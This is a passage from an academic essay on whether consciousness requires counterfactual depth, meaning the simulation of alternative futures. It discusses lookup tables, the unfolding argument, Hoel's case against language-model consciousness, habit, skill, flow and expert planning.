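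Block considers a related proposal to define intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without exponential growth in the computation required. He points out that anyone who adopts this definition already accepts his main claim, because the definition puts a condition on internal processing. He also doubts that the condition is enough. A computer that calculated the movements of every particle in a person's body could control a robot that behaved exactly as that person would. The computation would not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, but Block thinks the computer would be calculating trajectories rather than thinking.

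One way to shrink the 31,104-row table comes closer to planning. The agent could first combine the worths with the layout to find how much lies at the end of each path, and then consult a table of 1,296 rows. The first step uses information about where the actions lead, and the agent would go wrong if an experimenter altered that step's result. Requiring a small system to be sensitive to a wide range of changes therefore pushes it toward keeping track of consequences. It doesn't force the system to represent them as future situations, since the first step produces only four amounts of worth.

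### The unfolding argument

Even if the planner and the table differ internally, experiments on consciousness may be unable to show that the difference matters. *The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) raises this problem for theories that identify consciousness with a particular pattern of causal connections, such as integrated information theory and recurrent processing theory. Both imply that a purely feedforward network, which has no loops, is never conscious.

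The argument starts from the fact that scientists rely on people's reports, or on measures known to go with those reports, to find out whether they are conscious. Any network with loops has a feedforward counterpart that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, to any desired accuracy, although the counterpart usually needs many more neurons. The two networks would therefore give the same reports in every experiment. Researchers also cannot assume that one kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, since that is what they are trying to discover. A theory is therefore false if it accepts that the feedforward network is conscious, and no experiment can test its claim if it denies this.

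Doerig and colleagues imagine a surgeon who replaces the part of a patient's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant. The implant sends the same signals to the rest of the brain, so the patient still says that the rain sounds like music. Anyone who holds that consciousness requires feedback loops would have to conclude that the patient no longer consciously hears the rain, or give up the requirement.

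We can imagine a similar implant for planning. A surgeon removes the part of the planner's brain that compares the four futures and installs the 31,104-row table in its place. The patient still chooses well and still says, "I thought about going right, but B was better." If depth is simulation, the patient has lost it, but their reports haven't changed. For that to happen, the table would also have to supply what the patient says about rejected options, so each row would have to hold more than its two moves.

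Doerig and colleagues think the argument doesn't apply to theories based on function, among which they count predictive processing. Unfolding a network changes its wiring but can leave its function intact. They show that a feedforward network can still broadcast information to many processes, as global workspace theory requires, by copying it from layer to layer. In the same way, a feedforward planner can still evaluate four futures, so a theory of depth need not require loops. Their answer doesn't cover the table, which is a harder case because it removes that internal function and keeps only the inputs and outputs.

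One reply to the unfolding argument is that researchers may test theories using measures of brain activity, which would let them treat the two networks differently. Another appeals to our own experience as evidence unavailable to outside observers. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, respond that integrated information theory separates consciousness from anything measurable, so consciousness could not affect what people say. We could not then trust reports of experience, which the theory takes as its starting point.

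The first reply is stronger for counterfactual depth. Whether a system evaluates futures is a question about its internal states, and Jenner and colleagues investigated it in a chess network by altering those states. We can therefore find out that the implant has removed the simulation, but we cannot establish in this way that the patient has lost consciousness as a result.

### Static systems and continual learning

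Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, extends the problem to theories based on function. He compares what a theory predicts about a system's experience with what scientists infer from its behaviour. If replacing the system with one that behaves identically changes the theory's prediction, the theory is false, because the evidence stays the same. If the prediction depends only on behaviour, it can never conflict with the evidence, so Hoel calls the theory trivial.

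Used as theories of consciousness, the readings of depth fall on opposite sides of this dilemma. If depth is simulation, replacing the planner with the table changes the prediction from conscious to unconscious, even though the behaviour stays the same. If depth is sensitivity, the prediction follows the behaviour, and the theory is trivial by Hoel's standard.

Hoel's main target is the language model, a network that has stopped learning by the time people use it. In principle, a very wide network with a single hidden layer could reproduce its outputs, and a lookup table could reproduce that network's outputs. A theory could count the table as conscious only because of its outputs, so no informative theory could do so. Any theory that counts the language model as conscious because of some feature the table lacks faces the first half of the dilemma. Hoel concludes that, if an informative scientific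 theory of consciousness exists, language models are not conscious.

Hoel thinks humans escape this argument because they keep learning. He calls a system static if the same input always produces the same output, leaving aside randomness and changes that the inputs did not cause. He counts language models as static because each new reply depends on feeding the earlier conversation back in. A static table cannot replace a system that changes with each experience. A substitute could take the whole history as an extra input, but Hoel argues that its inputs would then differ from the original's. The escape works only if the learning continues whenever the system is conscious, and he treats such learning as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness.

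Under this condition, both the habit agent and a planner with a fixed model are static, even though the planner evaluates four futures each time. A model-free learner that is still adjusting its stored values is not static, although it evaluates no futures. If Hoel is right, counterfactual depth cannot be sufficient for consciousness on any reading, and compiling a plan matters only if the agent also stops learning.

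Whether the reward-as-cue agent is static depends on where the last result is stored. Its four entries do not change after training. If the agent remembers the last result itself, it can choose the circle on one trial and the square on the next when given the same pair of options, so it is not static. If an experimenter hands it a card with the last result at the start of each trial, the card is part of the input and the agent is static. Its choices are the same in both cases, and it is hard to see why the location of one stored result should decide whether a system can be conscious. Hoel might reply that such a small memory is not the kind of learning he means, but his definition does not make that distinction.

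Hoel also considers the objection that the dilemma applies to people. He answers that it is not clear whether a complete substitute for a human brain can be defined, whereas the steps in replacing a language model use known methods. Another objection is that the science of consciousness could be restricted to humans and ignore substitutes. He replies that nothing a language model said would then count as evidence that it was conscious. An earlier criticism held that a functionalist theory should change its predictions after a substitution. Hoel rejects this because predictions that always follow the behaviour make the theory trivial.

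His charge of triviality is too hasty when applied to the sensitivity reading. Scientists usually infer consciousness from reports, while sensitivity concerns how choices respond to changed consequences, so the two could disagree. If people reliably adjusted to a swap in the paths while sincerely denying any awareness of the choice, their reports would be evidence against a theory that equated consciousness with sensitivity. Hoel's case against simulation also assumes that only behaviour counts as evidence, a premise that critics of the unfolding argument reject.

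### What a test of sensitivity can settle

A sensitivity test is best used as evidence about which information affects an agent's choices. If an agent responds at once when an outcome loses its value, its choices depend on information about that outcome. If it also responds when two paths are swapped, its choices also depend on information about where its actions lead. The second test is stricter for a compiled policy, because training may have built a fixed layout into its parameters. Experimenters can make either test stricter by using combinations the agent has never met, too many for it to have stored.

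Failure is harder to interpret. The habit agent and the planner with a strong habit prior both keep going to B even though it is worthless, and only a test with larger differences in worth would separate them. An agent might also fail because it didn't get the information in a form it could use.

An agent that passes every test may be simulating the alternatives, but it may also be using a compact rule or, if the set of cases is small enough, a table. Neither its behaviour nor a world model recovered from its choices can show which it is using. The table in the example would pass all 31,104 tests, but someone first had to work out each answer by comparing four futures, and the sensitivity reading leaves out that earlier work.

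## Planning done in the past or held in reserve

The habit agent's two moves came from comparing four futures, and the agent may still be able to compare them. Neither fact changes what happens as it goes left, so the act itself has no counterfactual depth. But depth might belong to the agent rather than the act. An agent following a habit might have depth because it could plan, or because it once did, just as someone who knows Greek still knows it while sitting in silence.

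### The driver and the noisy brake

Maisto and colleagues describe a learner driver who at first gives driving full attention, then automates most of it and can do other things at the wheel. If the brake pedal makes a loud noise, the driver can start deliberating again. They regard habits that can give way to deliberation like this as the usual kind, and the rigid habits of overtrained or brain-damaged animals as extreme cases.

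Suppose there are three versions of the habit agent. The first has erased the model it planned with. The second has kept the model and the planning program, but nothing that could happen to it would start the program. The third has also kept both, and it compares the reward at the end of each trip with a stored number, 5. If the two differ, it plans the next trip afresh, much as the simulated rat returns to planning when confidence in its cached route falls below the threshold. If B's worth drops to 0 and each agent then makes ten trips, the first two agents get nothing. The third gets nothing on the first trip, then plans, goes to C on the other nine and collects 36.

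The monitor compares a reward that has already arrived with a number, so it does not need to look ahead, just as the driver only has to notice that the noise is unusual. The monitored agent therefore considers no more alternatives on the first trip than the others do. Any depth it has on that trip must come from what it could do.

Planning in reserve can still explain something about the agent's behaviour. Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, argues that social scientists may legitimately explain why a pattern of behaviour is resilient, as distinct from why it emerged or has continued. Similarly, the stored moves explain why the monitored agent goes left today, and the idle planner explains why we can rely on it to keep finding good outcomes if conditions change. This resilience is a fact about the agent across many possible trips, and it does not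 change the process behind any single trip.

An agent that notices a change and can plan may still have good reason not to. Maisto and colleagues suggest that an agent might weigh accuracy against complexity. If the habit is two-thirds as complex as the planner, the agent would choose the habit whenever it is more than about 67% accurate, even if the planner is perfect. Suppose we measure accuracy as the share of the best available worth. If B fell to 3, the habit would still earn 75% of what C offers, and the agent would keep it. If B fell to 2, the habit would earn only 50%, and the agent would plan.

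### What "can simulate" requires

If the "can" in Friston's phrase "can simulate multiple futures" refers to a capacity, the monitored agent has a depth of four the whole time it acts from habit, and the agent that erased its model has no depth.

The agent with the unreachable planner is harder to classify. It can simulate four futures in the sense that an engineer could start its planning program. But an engineer could also reinstall the program in the agent that erased it, or build one into a thermostat. To exclude these cases, a definition of depth must count only capacities that the agent's own processes could activate. The unreachable planner then adds no depth, although it would count in full if depth were a property of the stored model.

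The capacity also has to be available soon enough to matter. Whyte and colleagues hold that a belief is conscious because it can inform a choice among alternatives, at the right timescale and with enough precision to tell those alternatives apart. On their account, the belief need not actually be guiding a choice. They compare their view with dispositional theories of consciousness, which also appeal to what a mental state can do.

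Whyte and colleagues' account concerns beliefs, so it can give different answers for the same agent at the same moment, depending on the belief. A driver on a familiar road may have a precise belief that the car ahead is slowing, ready to inform a decision, and no comparable belief about the angle of their own ankle. Whyte and colleagues add that the threshold between the two cases varies with the task. Their claim that this capacity is both necessary and sufficient covers only humans and animals with similar brains. They are agnostic about very different systems, so their account leaves open the case of a simulated habit agent.

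The main difficulty for any capacity reading is that an agent's depth can depend on machinery it isn't using. Suppose someone deletes the monitored agent's planning program while the agent is walking towards the left-hand junction. Its next step and every computation it performs until it reaches B would stay the same, but its depth would fall from four to zero at the moment of deletion. If consciousness required depth, an experience could end without any change in the processing under way.

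A defender can reply that dispositions are real properties with a physical basis. A glass is fragile before anyone drops it, and deleting a program is a physical change. This reply works well for classifying agents. It is less convincing as an account of experience, because the defender has to explain how a program that isn't running contributes to what the agent is experiencing now.

### Autopilot, fatigue and sleep

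Psychologists distinguish traits, which are lasting features of a person, from states, which come and go. Depth could be either on Friston's wording, since a model that a system has evolved is a trait, while depth that varies with sleep and waking is a state. A driver on autopilot has depth as a trait, because they still have a model that covers other routes. If depth is the state of evaluating alternatives, they have none in their driving until something, such as a noise from the brake, makes them consider what else to do.

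The capacity to plan falls between the two, because a person can lose and regain it without using it. Maisto and colleagues mention that a second task or mental fatigue may prevent deliberation. A driver doing difficult mental arithmetic still knows the roads but might be unable to compare them at that moment.

| Case | Still has the model | Could start planning now | Is planning |
|---|---|---|---|
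| Driver choosing a route | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Driver on autopilot, alert to problems | Yes | Yes | No |
| Driver too tired or busy to deliberate | Yes | No | No |
| Person in dreamless sleep | Yes | No | No |
| Habit agent that erased its model | No | No | No |

The reason to prefer a capacity to a trait is that a trait would persist in dreamless sleep. Whyte and colleagues suggest how a capacity could lapse while the model survives. They simulated sleep by weakening the high-level model's predictions about how one state leads to the next, which reproduced the loss of a late brain response to unexpected patterns of sound. They propose that in non-REM sleep, when dream reports are less common, a further change weakens the connection between levels of the model. This would take the level that covers long periods "offline". The sleeper would then still have their knowledge of the roads but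 be unable to use it.

The line between the sleeper and the driver is not perfectly sharp, since a loud noise also wakes a sleeper, who can then plan. But the noise first has to restore the sleeper's capacity to plan, which the driver already has. The capacity reading therefore allows the driver on autopilot to meet Friston's condition and excludes the dreamless sleeper. This does not show that the driver is conscious of the road, because the condition may not be sufficient for consciousness. What drivers report about such journeys is a separate question.

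### Selection among systems and within one

An agent that can no longer plan may still be following the result of earlier planning. Friston denies that evolution is conscious because it selects "among competing systems" and not among futures within one system. This reason helps us decide whether the earlier planning matters for consciousness.

Both kinds of selection can produce the same response. If four equally common kinds of animal are each born with one of the four routes in the running example, and each leaves offspring in proportion to the worth of the outcome it reaches, then after ten generations about 90% of the population goes left and then right, and after twenty about 99% does. Each generation multiplies each route's share by its worth and rescales the shares to sum to one, which is Bayes' rule with worth in place of the likelihood.

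In that formal sense, the population tests four hypotheses and settles on the best. But some animals actually went to A, C and D. No animal considered these outcomes in advance and rejected them, and the survivors' reflex does not depend on any animal having looked ahead.

The location of selection isn't enough to draw Friston's contrast, however, because he also describes selection within one organism, among the dendritic spines of a single neuron (the tiny outgrowths through which it receives signals). A model-free learner also selects among responses within one system, by strengthening those that led to rewards, but it has to try them first. A planner selects among its own possible futures before any of them happens.

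### Four origins of one response

Suppose four agents all go left and then right because each has stored only those two moves. The first has an evolved reflex, the second cached the moves from its own plans, the third is a network distilled from its own search, and the fourth is a network trained on another system's search.

| Origin | What compared the alternatives | Simulated before they happened? | Did the agent that now acts make the comparison? |
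|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved reflex | Differences in reproduction among ancestors | No | No |
| Habit cached from the agent's own plans | The agent | Yes | Yes |
| Network distilled from its own search | The network and a search program together | Yes | In part |
| Network trained on another system's search | The other system | Yes | No |

If depth can pass from a process of planning to its product, the cached habit is the most likely to have it and the reflex the least likely. The distilled network is a mixed case. AlphaGo Zero's network guided the search it learned from, so it helped compare moves, but a separate program built the search tree. Its training also included something like evolutionary selection, because a new network replaced the old one only after beating it in a match. The chess transformer that learned from Stockfish's evaluations is less likely to have depth, because Stockfish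 did all the comparing.

### Whether a habit inherits depth

The case for inheritance begins with the fact that the response depends on the futures the agent rejected. The cached habit is "left, then right" because C was worth less than B. If C had been worth 6 when the agent was planning, the agent would have stored "right, then left". The reason for going left today therefore includes the three outcomes the agent turned down. People often describe their own habits this way. Someone who compared the trains last year and has taken the 7:40 ever since can say they take it because the others are slower, even on a morning when they don't think about trains.

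A defender can add that some delay between planning and acting is unavoidable. Even the planner in the example finishes its comparison before it takes a step. If a one-second gap does not remove the depth of the act, it seems arbitrary to say that a one-year gap does.

This argument is right that the length of the gap doesn't matter, but the two agents differ in what they keep. The planner sets off with its predictions, including that going right and then left leads to C, which is worth 4, and it could still have them a year later. The habit agent keeps the moves but discards the predictions, so it lacks them even if it acts a tenth of a second later. Similarly, the commuter who can still say that the other trains are slower has kept more than a habit.

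Inheritance would also give counterfactual depth to too many things. Suppose the planner paints "left, then right" on a signpost. The words depend on the rejected futures exactly as the habit does, but a signpost has no counterfactual depth. Requiring the same agent to plan and act would exclude the signpost and the network trained on another system's search. But suppose someone finds two identical notes with directions in a drawer, one written by a friend and one by themselves, and has forgotten how either came about. Following their own note gives them no more insight into the other routes than following the friend's.

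The inheritance view would also make depth permanent. A cached habit keeps its origin for as long as it exists, so the agent would have the same depth in dreamless sleep as while driving. Depth then could not explain changes in the level of consciousness, which is what Friston wanted it to do. It is more accurate to say that past planning left the agent with a response that suits the world than to say that the response still covers four futures.

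### A policy assembled by chance

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson published a thought experiment that makes the problem sharper. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns it into an exact physical copy of Davidson. Davidson held that the copy would have no thoughts, because its states would lack the history that gives thoughts their meaning. Many philosophers have found this hard to accept, since the copy would behave and function exactly as he did.

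If someone fills in the habit agent's two entries in the running example by tossing a coin for each, there is a one in four chance that they will read "left" and "right". If they do, the result is identical to the cached habit in every present respect. If depth is inherited from past planning, the agent with the cached habit has a depth of four and the coin-toss agent has none, even though no examination of the two could tell them apart.

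Someone who holds a historical account can accept this, because some properties do depend on the past. A burn counts as a sunburn only if the sun caused it, however closely it resembles one. Depth could be like that. A problem arises if depth is a condition for consciousness, because two physically identical agents could then differ in whether they are conscious, and the difference could not affect anything either of them did or reported.

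A more moderate historical account uses the past only to settle what a state stands for. Ruth Millikan, for example, explains what a representation is about through the functions that past selection gave to the mechanisms behind it. On such an account, the cached entry "left" might stand for the way to B, because leading to B is why the agent stored it. The habit would still have a depth of one at most, because the entry does not have the function of leading to A, C or D, the alternatives that lost to B. A planner assembled by chance would have no depth on this account, even while it scored all four plans, because its states would not yet stand for anything.

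Non-historical accounts avoid both results. They determine what a state represents by its present role, including how it would affect behaviour in other circumstances. A planner assembled by chance then has a depth of four from the start, and the two identical habits have none. This fits Friston's framework better, because he starts from the claim that a function of a system's current state can completely characterise the processes that interest him. History is still useful as evidence. A large network that learned from search might plausibly look ahead internally, whereas we would not expect a network with random parameters to do so.

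### Reactive, sentient and intentional behaviour

Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, also classify behaviour by its present mechanism. Reactive behaviour, like a thermostat's, responds to stimuli without anticipating the action's consequences. Sentient behaviour depends on planning with a model that has counterfactual depth. Intentional behaviour also aims at a particular end state. The researchers suggest that insects might reach the sentient level and mammals the intentional one. These technical definitions leave open whether the same approach could explain subjective experience.

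The habit agent counts as reactive. Friston and colleagues give the lookup table of a model-free learner as an example of reactive behaviour, because using it involves no inference about plans. The habit agent's two entries work in the same way, and the definition doesn't depend on how an agent acquired its table. The equation for sentient behaviour computes the probability of an action from its expected free energy, and a stored move doesn't require that calculation. This excludes a cached habit even though the habit is a result of planning and the accompanying text describes the influence of perception on action in sentient behaviour as "mediated by the results of planning".

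In this scheme, a habit prior is only one influence on the choice, alongside expected free energy, and *From self-organizing systems to subjective temporal extension* (2024) presents it the same way. The planner with a strong habit prior therefore counts as sentient and the habit agent does not, although both go to the worthless B.

Intentional behaviour relies on working backwards from the goal. The agent finds the states from which it could reach the goal in one move, then the states that lead to those, and so on until it arrives at its present state. It then avoids any move that would take it off the path. Friston and colleagues tested this on 100 puzzles that involved rearranging coloured balls on three towers, with agents that otherwise looked only one move ahead. The agent solved all the puzzles when it had an intended end state, but only those that needed four moves or fewer when it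 did not.

They remark in passing that an agent could learn its intended states from experience and so "make planning habitual". This would be a different kind of habit, because the agent would store a goal and still work out how to reach it. In the running example, suppose an agent has learned always to aim for B. If the two left-hand paths swap and the agent knows this, it works back from B, goes left twice and gets 5, which the value-reading agent could not do. If B's worth falls to 0, the agent still goes to B and gets nothing, as long as the penalty for leaving the path outweighs the 4 it would gain at C. Its behaviour is a habit by the devaluation test, but Friston and colleagues would classify it as intentional.

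## Conscious habit, skill and flow as test cases

Applying the readings of depth to simulated agents shows what each reading implies, but not whether depth has anything to do with consciousness, because simulated agents cannot report what they experience. People can, and they often act without working out the alternatives. Their reports create a problem, because the following claims each have some support but cannot all be true.

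1. People are conscious only when they have counterfactual depth.
2. People have counterfactual depth only while they simulate alternative futures.
3. People who act from habit, or who are absorbed in a skilled activity, simulate no alternatives.
4. People are conscious while they act in these ways.

If consciousness requires depth, and depth consists in simulation, then people acting from habit or skill, or in a state of flow, must either be simulating something or not be conscious. Treating depth as the capacity to simulate alternatives avoids this choice, since a person may have that capacity without using it. The remaining option is to deny that consciousness requires depth.

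The claims conflict only if they describe the same person at the same moment. A commuter who steers from habit while deciding what to cook is simulating alternatives, but none of them are about the road. A good test case would be someone who is clearly conscious but not planning anything.

### Armstrong's driver

In 1981 the philosopher David Armstrong discussed a well-known candidate, a long-distance lorry driver who suddenly "comes to" and realises that he has driven for miles without being aware of it. The driver must have perceived the road, because he kept to it and took the bends. Armstrong concluded that the driver had been perceiving without being aware that he was perceiving. He called the missing element introspective consciousness, thought of it as a kind of perception of one's own mind, and regarded it as the most interesting sense of "consciousness".

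If Armstrong is right, the driver is not a counterexample to the view that consciousness requires simulation, because he lacks both planning and the relevant kind of consciousness. Peter Carruthers went further, arguing from similar cases that an absent-minded driver's visual experience of the road is not conscious at all, so there is nothing it is like to have it.

Fred Dretske argued in 1993 that Armstrong's requirement is too strong. He held that an experience is conscious if it makes someone aware of something, even if they are not aware of the experience itself. On this view, the driver consciously saw the road but never attended to his seeing. Daniel Dennett explained such cases differently in 1991, as "rolling consciousness with swift memory loss". The driver may have been aware of each bend as he took it and forgotten it a few seconds later.

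Stopping the driver halfway and asking about the car in front would not settle the dispute, because no report can directly reveal what the moment before the question was like. A correct answer would fit Dretske's and Dennett's accounts, but it would also fit Armstrong's, because the question could make the driver notice a perception he already had. A wrong answer might only show that he had been attending to something else.

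The driver is also a weak test case because his mind was probably on other things, and he may have been comparing future courses of action the whole time. Even if he was fully conscious, his thinking about those other things would then have had counterfactual depth.

### What people notice of automatic actions

Experiments on rapid or practised movement suggest that people are aware of less of their own control than they think. Umberto Castiello, Yves Paulignan and Marc Jeannerod (1991) had participants reach for one of several rods. On some trials, the target changed as the hand began to move, and participants had to call out as soon as they noticed. The hand began to correct its path about 100 milliseconds after the change, but participants called out only at about 420 milliseconds. They probably noticed the change before they spoke, because producing a word takes time.

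Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump (2010) studied skilled typists using a program that secretly corrected some of their errors and inserted others. The typists tended to take credit for the corrections and accept blame for the inserted errors. But their typing slowed after real errors, including those the program had corrected, and not after the inserted ones. Whatever controls the keystrokes therefore detects errors that typists fail to report.

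Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr (2001) found that expert golfers remembered less than novices about the putts they had just made, although they knew far more about putting in general. This fits Dennett's suggestion that people soon forget automatic actions, but it also fits the view that the experts were never aware of the details.

These results support a limited version of the claim that habitual control is unconscious. They concern the fine control of movement, and the participants were awake and following instructions throughout. Someone who thinks consciousness requires simulation can accept that a typist is conscious of the sentence but not of how each finger moves. They would still need to show that the typist is simulating something whenever the typist is conscious of the sentence.

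### Flow

Flow is a harder case because people in flow are intensely aware of what they are doing. Psychologists use the word for complete absorption in a demanding task by someone with the skill to match it, such as a violinist playing a concerto or a surfer on a wave. People in flow often say that they feel effortlessly in control and lose themselves. A dancer in one interview study said, "I do not need to think a few steps ahead."

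Parvizi-Wayne, Sandved-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Forgetting ourselves in flow*, explain these reports using active inference. Training has made the violinist confident about what each movement will do and how it should sound. She has little left to find out, so expected free energy favours going straight for the outcome she prefers. Someone reaching for a cup of coffee is in the same position, but that task is easy enough to leave room for planning lunch. The violinist has to correct a slightly out-of-tune note at once, so nearly all her attention goes to what she hears and feels. Her situation also changes too quickly for distant plans to be useful, so she relies on knowing what to do as each moment cues the next action.

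When people plan less, some kinds of self-awareness disappear. Someone planning a holiday may picture themselves on the beach, and so experience themselves as an object in the future. Parvizi-Wayne and colleagues think that flow suppresses this experience, along with thoughts about what kind of person one is. A violinist in flow keeps a bodily sense of being the one who is playing, but she does not think about herself. On this account, her experience remains vivid even though she is no longer an object of it.

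Friston and Limanowski, who co-wrote the paper on flow, had earlier linked the degree of a system's consciousness to how far ahead it plans, which would seem to make flow a state of low consciousness. In the flow paper, the temporal depth of a person's model instead corresponds to the kind of self-awareness they have, from a bare bodily sense of acting to an awareness of their own history. This in effect replaces the claim that consciousness requires depth with the weaker claim that self-reflection does.

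Flow is a problem for the claim that consciousness increases with counterfactual depth, because it combines shallow planning with vivid experience. It does not refute a requirement for some minimal depth. Parvizi-Wayne and colleagues distinguish flow from habit, which they describe as a direct mapping from states to actions. In flow, a person still chooses actions using beliefs about the present state and about where actions lead, so they call it "partially deliberative". Someone who plans this short-sightedly may still compare two futures, as the planner does once it has reached the left-hand junction. That would be enough if consciousness requires only that an agent consider more than one future.

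Flow also raises difficulties for the capacity reading. Parvizi-Wayne and colleagues say that flow leaves a person's general capacity for mental time travel intact but reduces their ability to use it during flow. The violinist is then like the driver who is too busy to deliberate. If consciousness required being able to start planning now, she would count as unconscious while absorbed in the music. A defender might answer that she must have had the ability, because a badly wrong note makes her stop and plan. But the note seems to end the state that was preventing her from planning, as a loud noise wakes a sleeper.

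The evidence for this account is limited and comes mainly from interviews conducted after flow and from brain-imaging studies. Those studies found lower activity during flow in the default mode network, brain regions associated with imagining possibilities and thinking about oneself. That network has several functions, so lower activity does not show which of them has lapsed. Parvizi-Wayne and colleagues present a diagram of their model but no simulations, and they acknowledge that the diagram does not show how shallow planning becomes during flow.

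They also think that any long performance alternates between flow and ordinary thought. One ballet dancer recalled thinking, as she danced, that she was going to "nail" the next balance. On their account this was a break in flow, although nobody watching could have seen it. A performer's memory of a vivid evening may therefore come partly from moments when she was planning.

The feeling of effortlessness is no better as evidence that planning has stopped. Parvizi-Wayne and colleagues borrow a formula that equates mental effort with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities that plans get from expected free energy and those they get from the habit prior. Suppose the planner in the running example multiplies its scores by 5. With no initial preference among the four plans, its effort is 1.35 nats. After 99 repetitions of "left, then right", this falls to 0.02 nats. If B then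 becomes worthless, choosing C against the habit takes 4.63 nats of effort. The planner compares all four futures each time, so by this measure a choice can be almost effortless without any loss of depth. Parvizi-Wayne and colleagues apply the formula to the mental act of concentrating on the music, which has itself become a habit, not to the movements of the bow.

### Planning in expert players

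If practice always replaced planning with stored responses, experts should plan less than beginners. Chess players seem to use both planning and stored responses. According to *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players*, they imagine sequences of moves and replies, and they also remember typical arrangements of pieces and the moves that usually suit them. Better play could come from looking further ahead or from recognising more patterns.

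Bas van Opheusden and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, separated these possibilities with a simpler game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a row wins. Despite its simple rules, the game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions. The researchers fitted a search program to people's moves to estimate how far ahead each person looked, and checked the program against choices, response times and eye movements. Planning depth increased with expertise, both in the laboratory and among people playing a mobile version. Experts also remembered positions more accurately, so they had learned more patterns without giving up search.

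*People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* includes a model of expert play that uses an average of 636 search steps, estimated from people who had played for hours. This corresponds to looking about five moves ahead. There are more than 45 million possible sequences of five moves from an empty board, so the model examines only a small selection. At most three of the five moves are the player's own and the others depend on the opponent, so this look-ahead is closer to temporal depth than to counterfactual depth. The model's choices resemble people's, but this does not show that players consciously picture hundreds of positions.

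People can also adjust how far they plan. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, participants traced a path on a phone to collect every "gem" in a grid without passing any point twice. Some puzzles could be solved by always going to the nearest gem, while others required planning up to eight gems ahead. Participants tended to plan about as deeply as the puzzle required. An expert who plans only one step ahead in an easy case may therefore plan much further in a hard one.

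Skilled action therefore sometimes involves simulation, and an expert thinking over a move is no counterexample to the claim that consciousness requires depth. Board games and surfing may differ mostly in the time available. But the results do not support the stronger claim that consciousness increases with depth, because experts look further ahead than beginners and there is no sign that a beginner looking at the same board is less conscious.

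### Confidence, availability and shared beliefs

Several theories within active inference base consciousness on something other than the number of futures a system considers. In *Consciousness in active inference*, Deane (2021) bases it on what he calls subjective valuation, a system's estimate of how reliably its own actions will bring about the outcomes it needs. The system makes this estimate at several timescales at once, from correcting a movement to judging how well life in general is going. Deane argues that choosing plans by their expected free energy does not produce experience.

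People experience the estimate as feeling. Someone learning a difficult piece of music may progress more slowly than they expected and feel bad about it, which lowers their confidence in what they are doing and encourages them to switch to something more manageable. Deane uses a general loss of this confidence to explain depersonalisation, a disorder in which people feel detached from themselves and the world can look flat. Flow would be the opposite case. Parvizi-Wayne and colleagues suggest that flow is pleasurable because performers expect their skill to have faded and find that they are doing better than they predicted.

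On Deane's account, a person acting from habit can be conscious as long as they are still gauging how well things are going. A purely habitual system, such as the agent with two stored moves, has no estimate of its own reliability and would not be conscious. The monitored agent, which compares its reward with a stored number, has a crude estimate, but only at one timescale and with no rival plans to weigh. Deane also thinks the nematode *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, is unlikely to be conscious because it shows no sign of a model of control that reaches into the future. A hungry nematode moves about more, in a random search, whereas hungry rodents, ants and bees go to places where they have found food before.

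On this reasoning, planning is still a background condition for consciousness. Subjective valuation sets the system's confidence in competing courses of action, so the system must have courses of action to compare. Deane therefore shows that considering more futures isn't what makes a moment conscious, but not that a creature could be conscious without any counterfactual depth.

Deane's account also has to explain why some people who take powerful psychedelic drugs report vivid experience without any sense of self. Deane suggests that the drugs make the results of the person's actions so unpredictable that the brain stops representing itself as in control. He argues that valuation and consciousness both continue even then. If he is right, a model of oneself as an agent planning ahead is typical of consciousness but not necessary for it.

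Whyte and colleagues looked for what active inference models of standard consciousness experiments have in common, and concluded that a belief is conscious because it can inform a choice. They avoid speculating about what consciousness is for outside those experiments. A driver whose hands steer from habit is still choosing where to look, and beliefs about the road can inform that choice. Unlike a person with a habit, an animal with a brain like ours that had only stored responses would have no beliefs available for choosing anything, so it would not be conscious on this account.

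In *A beautiful loop*, Laukkonen, Friston and Chandaria (2025) propose three conditions for consciousness. First, a system has to simulate a model of its world, which determines what it can know and act on. Second, inferences have to compete to enter that model, and the winners are those that coherently reduce uncertainty over the long term. Third, the system has to share its beliefs throughout itself in a continuing loop, which they call epistemic depth. Because of this loop, the model includes the knowledge that it exists, which they distinguish from self-consciousness.

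Epistemic depth does not measure how many futures a system considers. The agent with two stored moves meets none of the three conditions, but a different habitual system might meet them all. It could maintain a rich model of its surroundings, share it throughout the system and still look up every action in a table. Reducing uncertainty over the long term involves the future, but does not obviously require comparing one's own possible actions. A network that computes its answer in a single pass would fail because it has no loop. Requiring a loop exposes the theory to the unfolding argument in a way that counting futures does not.

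The accounts resolve the conflict among the four claims in different ways.

| Account | Claim it rejects | What it implies for a person steering from habit |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, with depth as simulation | People are conscious of what they do from habit | Perceives the road but is not conscious of doing so |
| Whyte and colleagues | Only active simulation counts | Conscious of whatever could inform a choice |
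| Parvizi-Wayne and colleagues | Consciousness in general requires depth | Conscious, without reflecting on themselves |
| Deane | Simulating alternatives is what makes a person conscious | Conscious while gauging how well things are going |
| Laukkonen and colleagues | Consciousness requires comparing one's own futures | Conscious of whatever enters the shared model |

### A fast guess and a slow revision

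Perception offers a parallel to compiled action. People recognise many objects within about 150 milliseconds, which seems too fast for repeated exchanges between areas of the brain. *Hybrid predictive coding* (Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that combines a fast guess with a slow revision. In predictive coding, each layer of a network predicts the activity of the layer below, and the network adjusts its beliefs over many cycles to reduce the errors. The hybrid model adds bottom-up connections, which use amortised inference to produce a belief in a single sweep. These connections learn from the beliefs the slow process reaches, much as a compiled policy learns from a planner.

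The model learned to classify images of handwritten digits. With 10 cycles per image, it performed about as well as it did with more, while standard predictive coding failed to learn. With 100 cycles, the two did not differ significantly. The slow process helped more when data were scarce. After 100 training images, the full model still performed well, but the fast sweep alone did poorly.

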